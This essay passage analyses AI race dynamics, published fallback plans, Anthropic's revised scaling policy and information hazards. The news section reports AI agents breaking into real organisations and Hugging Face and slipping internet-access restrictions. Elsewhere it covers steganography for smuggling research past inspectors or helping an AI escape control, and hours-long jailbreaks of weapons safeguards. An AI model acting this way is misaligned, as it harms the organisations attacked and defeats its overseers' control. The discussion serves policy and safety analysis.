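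Larsen's reply is strongest for officials who already expect a race, because reading about one barely changes their expectations. It is a weaker answer to Ngo's worry about undecided legislators, or about Chinese officials trying to predict what Americans will do. It also doesn't address the use of *AI 2040* as an excuse by officials who already want to race, who learn nothing new from it but can now quote safety advocates who treat racing as normal.

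Kokotajlo has since moved closer to Ngo by favouring domestic regulation before a deal. One of his reasons, according to Rodriguez and Cox, is that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. In the assurance game, this dependence protects the United States if it waits alone, and it could lower the threshold as much as a formal guarantee would. The argument is weaker for China, which would gain little protection from slowing down alone if American progress doesn't similarly depend on Chinese progress.

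### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple AI race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. Players didn't know what the other was choosing that round, but they could see the other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

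| Player's choice | Earnings if the rival chose Safe | Earnings if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

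In any single round, choosing Unsafe always earns more than choosing Safe, so the rounds aren't assurance games. Over a whole race, the risk of a setback can make Safe the better choice. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 each. A player who always chose Unsafe against one of them would earn 121.6 if no setback occurred. That player's average earnings would be 109.4 with a 10% risk of a setback, still more than by staying safe, but only 48.6 with a 60% risk.

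The analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%.

The most reliable other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe themselves, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 or 1.9, depending on the statistical model. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, although this link was weaker in the fullest model.

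Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is less firm. In one model, after both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.048). In a similar model that left out first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.113). The main findings are exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as proof that one player's choice caused the next.

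The game also differs from real AI development in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone, including countries that had waited. Real governments could be more reckless than the players, since others would bear part of the harm, but they could also have a stronger reason to reach a deal.

### Announcing that one will race

Players couldn't send messages, so the experiment didn't test what happens when somebody announces a plan to race. They reacted to what their rivals had done. This suggests that a published fallback would do less to start a race than a rival's decision to drop its safeguards, at least when each side can see what the other is doing. When they can't, as with secret AI projects, a published plan may be among the best evidence they have.

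The wording of an announcement matters too. Some AI companies' safety policies already contain escape clauses that release a company from a commitment if its rivals don't keep a similar one. A government could likewise promise to stay safe unless its rival races. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results, this approach did best when the maximum risk was 90%. At lower levels of risk, players did better by starting with Unsafe. Announcing the promise could make waiting more attractive to the rival, who would know that the government would hold back too.

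A government that announces it will race if it is "left behind" would give rivals a reason to start racing first. A rival can pull ahead by having better engineers or more chips while keeping every safeguard, so its own restraint couldn't prevent a race. The government can avoid this problem by publishing a fallback that specifies which actions would trigger a race, such as deploying a model without agreed tests.

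Even a clear promise to copy a rival's behaviour can go wrong if somebody makes a mistake. Suppose two players each copy the other's last choice, but one starts with Unsafe by mistake. In the second round the other player chooses Unsafe and the first returns to Safe, and they keep alternating until the game ends. A government that misread a power cut at a foreign data centre as preparation for a secret training run could start the same cycle. A published fallback would therefore be safer if it required an inspection or a meeting before anyone raced in response.

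## A test case: Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful AI models if it couldn't make them safe enough, and dropped the promise in February 2026. Its new policy lists what every AI company ought to do and the fewer things Anthropic will do even if the others don't. The industry-wide rules are a first plan, and the shorter list is a fallback. Anthropic published both, so people's reactions give some evidence about how publicizing a fallback affects effort, defeatism and racing.

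### The choice in 2023

In 2023, people who worried about AI disagreed about what to ask for. Some wanted governments to slow AI directly, chiefly by limiting the computing power a company could use to train a model. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was one of them. Others backed *conditional pause commitments*, in which a developer promises to stop training or deployment if a model reaches a stated capability before stated safeguards are in place.

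Supporters of conditional pauses thought that many more people would accept them than would accept an immediate limit. Someone who considers AI harmless can still agree to stop if a model proves able to copy itself onto other computers, because they don't expect that to happen. No company has to give up anything it is already doing. A later pause would also give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and clearer evidence of danger might make governments willing to maintain it longer. But an immediate limit is simpler to explain and harder to game, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time.

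Holden Karnofsky had helped develop the conditional approach with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In his October 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that he would have the whole world pause at once if it were up to him, but was less sure about a pause that only some developers joined. He expected a much broader consensus around conditional pausing, and thought this would make good regulation easier to get. Conditional commitments were therefore already a fallback for Karnofsky, and he publicized them while also stating what he preferred.

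*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* made a similar case. It argued that voluntary action by companies wasn't enough and that a sufficiently competent government would regulate immediately. But it also argued that company policies would make regulation easier by showing officials what developers already did. The essay *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* predicted that the policies would do harm by default and recommended the risk management methods that other industries use. It also objected that the name "responsible scaling" could mislead policymakers into thinking that companies had the risks under control.

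### The first policy and its escape clauses

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks.

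The policy also contained an escape clause in case rivals were less careful. METR had suggested such clauses in 2023 because it feared that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Under METR's wording, a company could continue only if it thought other developers' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe.

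Anthropic's first escape clause was narrow. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened the clause in a footnote to the second version of the policy, in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

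OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's clause didn't require a release and could apply before the rival had finished its model.

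One company's use of an escape clause can trigger another's. Suppose five companies have such clauses, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all four of a company's rivals keep theirs is then only about 66%. In the other 34% of cases, the company could relax its own safeguards, which would give the remaining companies another reason to relax theirs.

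### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, as in the opening of version 2.2 (2025). Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for everyone.

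| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
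| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | Extend protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later AI systems | Describe the systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that leads to a catastrophe |
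| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and search the logs for problems, and test its models' behaviour systematically | Make a strong argument that nobody, including hostile states and the company's own chief executive, could use the systems to cause a catastrophe, and that the systems won't cause one themselves |

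Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard by itself for known weapons and for sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. The fallback differs most from the first plan in the other two rows, where the recommendations would probably require what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries, in this case theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run it. Anthropic no longer promises to reach that level alone.

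Several weaker obligations replaced the general pause commitment. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

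If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must use the Risk Report to compare its safeguards with theirs and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. For now, Anthropic will count a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

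Anthropic will still delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

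Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could loosen them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now begins with looser safeguards and will tighten them if competitors adopt strict ones or if it has a clear lead. The change matters because Anthropic expects that it will often have poor evidence about rivals. When it couldn't tell what a rival was doing, the old policy required it to keep its stricter safeguards, but the new one lets it carry on with the looser ones.

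Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already running, including programs that screen conversations for help with weapons, controls on which customers can bypass those programs, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security measures against theft. It has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has sections for the industry-wide recommendations and the commitments related to competitors.

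### Why Anthropic didn't hold the fallback in reserve

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), a post giving his own views, he explains that he had come to think the old commitments were badly designed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company so severely that the effect would be similar.

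The old policy also put pressure on the people assessing the models, because crossing a threshold would have had such serious consequences. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model lacked dangerous abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a policy that penalizes a company for finding danger gives the company a reason not to look hard for it, and outsiders can't easily tell how hard the company looked.

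Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping to make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone". He argues that a company that paused there would seem to be giving a false alarm, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

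Anthropic could have kept the old policy and saved the new one for the day it used the escape clause. It could also have published the new policy as what it would do on that day. Karnofsky doesn't think either option would obviously have been wrong, but one of his objections is that employees would have had two incompatible lists of safety work. Managers would have had to tell them, loudly, to follow the newer list, which would have undermined much of the point of waiting. The same difficulty affects any fallback that a large company must prepare in advance, since a plan that thousands of employees are carrying out is hard to keep secret or describe as hypothetical.

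He also worried that if Anthropic used its escape clause and nobody reacted, rivals would conclude that a company could scrap its commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought an early change, with reasons, would do less to encourage a race than a sudden one under pressure. This is a strong argument for announcing a fallback before using it, but a weaker one for giving up the first plan at the same time. Anthropic could have published the new policy as a fallback and kept the pause commitment in force until a model crossed a threshold, though the pressure on its assessors would then have continued.

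### The argument over broken promises

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that most news coverage described the change as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get a different impression and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

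In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He cited an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

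After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been describing the limits the policy set, and hadn't claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then shares them under a clause that lets it rewrite its privacy policy. Hubinger's reading fits his literal words, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually pause", which depended partly on whether its leaders would change the policy first.

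People may also have made important decisions because of the promise. A commenter, aysja, argued that some had chosen careers because of it, and that ordinary revisions adjust safeguards rather than remove the central commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had expected fundamental changes from the beginning. He was surprised that people had given so few details about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

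Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, gave a fairly specific account in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints. He says Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and that when it later did, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. His account shows that employees used the policy to justify working at Anthropic, but not how many people changed their plans because of it.

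Hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy just because it had promised to. Habryka called the policy unworkable and thought the company should never have published it. He wants Anthropic to stop developing more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but thinks stopping only because of the policy would look like self-sabotage. He still thinks people should hold the company to account. In his view, the promise helped its staff gain social approval for working there, and many of them are now very rich.

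Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change, then came to support it on balance. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the third option, dropping the promise openly and adding new ways for outsiders to check the company. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but thinks the change will make people less willing to trust Anthropic's new commitments.

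The escape clause shows that a public but inconspicuous fallback does little to inform people. Rivals and policy specialists could read it from the start, while people who talked to employees heard mainly about the promise. If Anthropic had said prominently in 2023 that it would pause only if its competitors did too, it would have received less credit but also had less trust to lose. Mowshowitz adds that a clear condition would have given other companies more reason to join in.

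### Whether conditional promises displaced direct limits

Habryka also thinks the conditional approach drew effort away from a better plan. He argues that most of the AI safety community's resources went into it after 2023, both to organisations that test for dangerous capabilities and to people working on commitments inside companies and governments. His rough guess is about 60% of the talent and funding. He now regards conditional commitments as dead and wants people to campaign for limits that take effect immediately.

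Other people in the thread disputed the figures. A METR staff member said that only two or three of its employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety when it hired them. Another commenter replied by naming more than a dozen employees who had been around the field for years and would probably have done related work elsewhere. The two counts measured different things, so METR's hiring might have taken few researchers away from technical projects and still have absorbed people who could have campaigned for direct limits.

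One commenter who had disagreed with Habryka about these policies conceded that Habryka's view had "aged better than mine" and planned to write about why. The commenter nonetheless rejected significant parts of Habryka's argument.

A supporter of the conditional approach drew the opposite lesson, arguing that political will for slowing AI had turned out much weaker than people hoped, and that this was even worse news for campaigns for an immediate pause than for conditional promises. The supporter had seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs. Habryka answered that political support was about what he had expected in 2023, or slightly better. He had never thought a short pause would achieve much by itself, but had hoped it would make later pauses easier.

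Neither side can show what would have happened if more people had campaigned for direct limits. If political will depends mainly on shocks, such as an accident that frightens voters, working on conditional promises instead probably did little to reduce the chance of direct limits. If it depends on years of lobbying, that choice could have reduced the chance a lot. The conditional approach also achieved something, since several laws now require developers to have safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic pioneered.

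A commenter pointed out that when laws require companies to follow their own safety frameworks, a company can reduce its legal obligations by weakening its framework. The commenter also noted that the EU's code of practice for AI requires developers to proceed only if they judge the most serious risks acceptable. Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties, so version 3.0 of its voluntary policy didn't automatically change them. But other companies and regulators may treat the voluntary policy as a guide to what is reasonable.

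### Whether Anthropic weakened the political will it cites

Karnofsky cites weak political will as a reason for Anthropic not to bind itself to pause. Some critics replied that Anthropic had helped weaken it. One commenter accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of deliberately making a pause seem not worth considering. The commenter wanted him to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, and that the world should treat it as "a Plan A". Another complained that Karnofsky had put his most important sentence, that "we can't leave this up to the companies", deep in a very long post.

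Williams and Freund make a milder version of this criticism. They argue that if only strong regulation can stop companies from undercutting one another, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. A defender of the company answered that version 3.0 was itself a push for regulation, because in it Anthropic published risks, described the rules the industry needed and invited outside evaluators to judge the company. A critic replied that gathering information voluntarily wouldn't stop any company from training the next model.

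Karnofsky expects officials to interpret the change in one of two ways. They might decide that companies don't take their own safety recommendations seriously and that governments can ignore them too. Or they might decide that even a company founded to make AI safe can't manage the risks without regulation. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true, and he wasn't willing to keep accepting the old policy's drawbacks just to hide them.

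This is a good argument for honesty, but the conclusion officials draw probably depends on what else the company tells them. A minister who reads only that Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment will learn that the company is less cautious than she thought. She will learn that the company wants her to act only if she also reads the industry-wide recommendations. Karnofsky wrote his post for highly engaged readers, so very few ministers will have seen his explanation.

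### The pauses and pledges of 2026

Six months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic wrote in a post from 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

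OpenAI had also paused some work. Axios reported in August that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model.

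These pauses show that companies can stop some of their work without a public promise to do so, but not that the old promise was unnecessary. Anthropic's pause covered only certain kinds of training and evaluation, whereas the old commitment could have halted its progress for years. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt its own interests. Going without some training environments for a few weeks probably doesn't meet that test.

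According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Like February's version 3.0, the essay separated what Anthropic would do alone, in this case embedding evaluators, from what needed everyone's participation. But the commitment to embedded evaluators went further than version 3.0, which required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

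Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's unilateral commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg preferred that Meta make its own decisions. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The coordinated slowdown would have needed government help, and the US government's first response was dismissive.

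### Effort, defeatism and racing

The old policy gives some support to the idea that people work harder when failure has serious consequences. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons. Habryka doubted this, estimating that people could get around the protections in roughly ten hours. Another commenter noted that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which the protections weren't meant to cover. Someone involved in the original test confirmed this and said that a later method of getting around the protections for biological weapons took about 40 hours of work. They said they reported that weakness and it has since been fixed.

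But a harsher penalty didn't produce more effort once the target seemed out of reach. Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared as Anthropic began preparing for the next safety level, and staff could either try long shots or make small improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running a 5K, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. The effort model predicts the same result, because people gain nothing from extra work that doesn't change the odds. Karnofsky admits it is an open question whether the Roadmap's easier goals will motivate staff as well as the threat of a pause did. He also led the change, so his account of the old policy's failures is not independent evidence.

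A company can also weaken its own safety requirements. In May 2025, the month when the ASL-3 protections became necessary, Anthropic removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers in question didn't depend much on it. That may be right, but the timing shows how a developer can avoid a pause without using an escape clause.

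There is little sign that publishing the fallback made Anthropic give up on the first plan. Amodei made his most prominent appeal for a slowdown less than seven months later. Karnofsky had argued that the leader of a race is the most credible person to offer a draw, since nobody can accuse the leader of being afraid to lose. Mowshowitz thought in April that Anthropic was arguably in the lead, so on this reasoning its decision not to pause may have made the appeal more persuasive. The summer's break-ins could also explain why Amodei spoke when he did and why Altman agreed with him.

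The change led some people outside the company to give up on voluntary promises. Hubinger advised people to put less weight on scaling policies because those policies had always depended on becoming law, which he now considered extremely unlikely. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, saying that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024 and that in 2026 "racing is the right move". Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed what Dalrymple said about voluntary commitments, but not the sentence about racing. Dalrymple based his defense of racing on the strategic situation rather than on Anthropic's permission.

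Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI published its adjustment clause ten months before version 3.0, so that clause is not an example. Anthropic had widened its escape clause about six months before OpenAI published, so OpenAI could have copied the idea. But METR had recommended such clauses to every developer in 2023, and both companies could have taken the idea from METR.

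Anthropic's promise might have restrained its rivals if they had believed it. A critic of version 3.0 compared it to nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens retaliation it might not want to carry out, because the threat prevents the first attack. On this view, Anthropic shouldn't drop the promise just because a pause would set the company back once a race has started. But nuclear retaliation would hurt the attacker, while a company that pauses alone gives its competitors an advantage. Karnofsky thinks some developers close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. Such a company would race even if it were sure Anthropic would wait, so the two wouldn't be in an assurance game, and a promise to wait wouldn't restrain it.

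The effect of publicity is hard to separate from everything else that happened. In February 2026 Anthropic both published a fallback and adopted it, and a withdrawn promise affects rivals and employees differently from one still in force. The escape clause had been public since 2023, so there was no earlier period when nobody knew about a fallback. The political climate, the company's commercial success and the abilities of its models all changed over the same years.

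A fairer comparison is with a company that made the same change without telling anyone. Mowshowitz thought that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, the company was already relying mostly on its own judgement of what was reasonable rather than on fixed limits. If he is right, Anthropic would have behaved much the same had it kept quiet, but its written policy would have been stricter than its practice. In that case, publishing the fallback lost Anthropic some trust that it no longer deserved, and gave governments a more accurate idea of what it would do without regulation.

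## What a published plan tells rivals

Rival developers as well as governments read Anthropic's new policy, and rivals could learn from it that the company would hold back a dangerous model only until it lost its lead. Even an honest, accurate fallback plan can harm whoever publishes it, because others can use the information in it.

The standard treatment of this problem is *Information Hazards* (2011) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which defines an *information hazard* as a risk of harm from spreading true information, or from the possibility that someone will spread it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a skilled reader can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something already public. For example, a document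 about a country's worst vulnerabilities saves attackers from searching through countless options. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information.

Attention hazards are the most likely of the three to affect fallback plans, since most of these plans draw on public facts. But hiding a plan can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

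### What a fallback can reveal

A fallback usually has a *trigger*, the event that puts it into effect. Suppose Washington announces that it will leave a treaty if it finds more than 100,000 undeclared AI chips in China. A Chinese official who wants to cheat now knows that hiding 90,000 is fairly safe. An American company that would rather race knows what evidence to look for or exaggerate. Yet a cautious rival can also use a clear trigger to avoid a race, and staying just below the limit does little damage if the limit is low enough. One of *AI 2040*'s authors wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement that a secret project with 100,000 chips wouldn't give a country much advantage under Plan A. It might under Plan S, because nobody else would be developing AI.

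A fallback can also show how long its authors can hold out, which is useful to anyone negotiating with them. Suppose Beijing values the strict treaty that Washington wants at 6, a weaker treaty at 8 and no treaty at 4, and that a year's delay reduces the value of any outcome by a tenth. If Beijing expects a 50% chance that Washington would settle for the weaker treaty after a year, and no treaty otherwise, waiting is worth 5.4, so it signs the strict one now. But if it reads in a published plan that Washington will definitely settle, waiting is worth 7.2, so it holds out for the weaker treaty.

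Hostile intelligence services would be most interested in a plan's weak points. *AI 2040* acknowledges one in a footnote to its transparency plan. A country breaking the deal could hide research inside the channels that inspectors monitor by using *steganography*, the concealment of a message in ordinary-looking data. The footnote could give a starting point to a spy, or to an AI system trying to escape control if the plan was in its training data, but it can also give one to inspectors. A reader who noticed the footnote asked the authors to measure how much information a cheat could smuggle out this way.

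Competing companies can use technical knowledge directly. One of the scenario's authors thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without making some algorithmic progress as a side effect. If so, a fallback plan that explains a safety method in detail may also help a rival build a stronger model.

Finally, a fallback that suddenly appears or takes effect may reveal that its authors have found something alarming. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can help others repeat it. If a company stopped training because its newest model could do AI research unaided, competitors would learn that such a model was possible. The company would also struggle to keep its reason secret, because governments and rivals are unlikely to act on an unexplained pause. It could publish what the model did without saying how it trained the model, but experts who couldn't repeat the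 result might not believe it.

Countries outside a deal would also read the plan. Another reader of *AI 2040* imagines small states that expect the United States and China to shut them out of power for good, so they develop biological weapons and threaten to destroy the biosphere unless the two powers give way. This is an extreme case, but a published agreement between two countries gives all the others time to prepare a response.

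### Threats, surprises and rescues

Some fallbacks work only if rivals know about them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes one. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, then attack data centres if those failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

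A small example shows why the threat has to be public. Suppose a state values a successful bid for dominance at 20, restraint at 5 and a bid that ends in sabotage at −10. If it thinks its rivals have only a 10% chance of stopping it, a bid is worth 17 on average, so it goes ahead. If it knows that they will try and would succeed 60% of the time, a bid is worth only 2, less than restraint, so it holds back. If the rivals kept their plan secret, the state would still make its bid, and they would have to carry out the attack to stop it.

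However, they can't publish their method. If the state learned which software flaw or power line they meant to attack, it could fix the weakness. If that cut the chance of successful sabotage to 30%, a bid would be worth 11. A government that relies on sabotage therefore has to publicize the threat without revealing the method, which makes it hard to convince anyone that the threat is real.

Rivals may also struggle to tell when to act, because a bid for dominance, unlike a missile launch, could look much like an ordinary training run. If they act too early, they would be attacking a commercial project, but if they wait for certainty, they may act too late. Sabotage may gain little time if the developer keeps copies of its model elsewhere. It could also start a war, which is why MIRI's researchers rated their own scenario of mutual sabotage threats high risk.

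*AI 2040*'s provision for destroying data centres after a treaty collapses rests on a similar idea. Hendrycks complained in the AI Futures Project's comments that the scenario didn't cite MAIM, and the team apologized and promised to add a footnote. The provision doesn't deter small or hidden breaches, and another commenter gave a historical reason to expect them. Serious people advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but it never happened, and the commenter thinks countries are much more likely to interfere with each other quietly and deniably. Threats can't prevent covert interference unless inspectors can detect it. Hendrycks and his co-authors evidently see the need for verification, since he says it takes up about a third of the discussion of MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

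States sometimes have a reason to be vague about what they would do. Bostrom explains that a threat to launch a nuclear first strike is hardly believable, because carrying it out would do so much harm to the attacker. A threat to take a step that only raises the risk of nuclear war is easier to believe, but it depends on uncertainty about how leaders would behave in a crisis. He suggests that the superpowers may have left their Cold War plans ambiguous partly for this reason. Publishing a fallback plan that specified exactly how Washington would react to each provocation could weaken such a threat.

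Other fallbacks work only if rivals don't know about them. President Kennedy prepared one during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to a much later account by his secretary of state, Dean Rusk. If the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept refusing to remove his missiles from Cuba, a former UN official would ask the UN secretary-general to propose trading them for American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy could then accept what looked like somebody else's idea. He never used the plan. If Khrushchev had known about it, he could have waited for the offer, as Beijing does in the treaty example.

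A rescue measure, such as equipment for cutting off data centres after an AI system escapes control, usually works about as well whether it is published or kept secret. Most rivals have no reason to defeat it, because the same disaster would hurt them. The people who would operate it need to know about it, and the access codes should stay secret. Apart from those two requirements, the case for publishing it depends mainly on how publication affects supporters and governments rather than on what rivals learn.

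### Two models of what rivals should know

A plan can also reveal how far ahead its authors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this kind of knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

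A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* represents enmity. When it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
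| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that knows nothing about either side's capability has an even chance of winning with full safety. Cutting safety a little would improve its chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster cancels the gain. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it takes more risk. With a capability of 0.5 out of a possible 2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.25.

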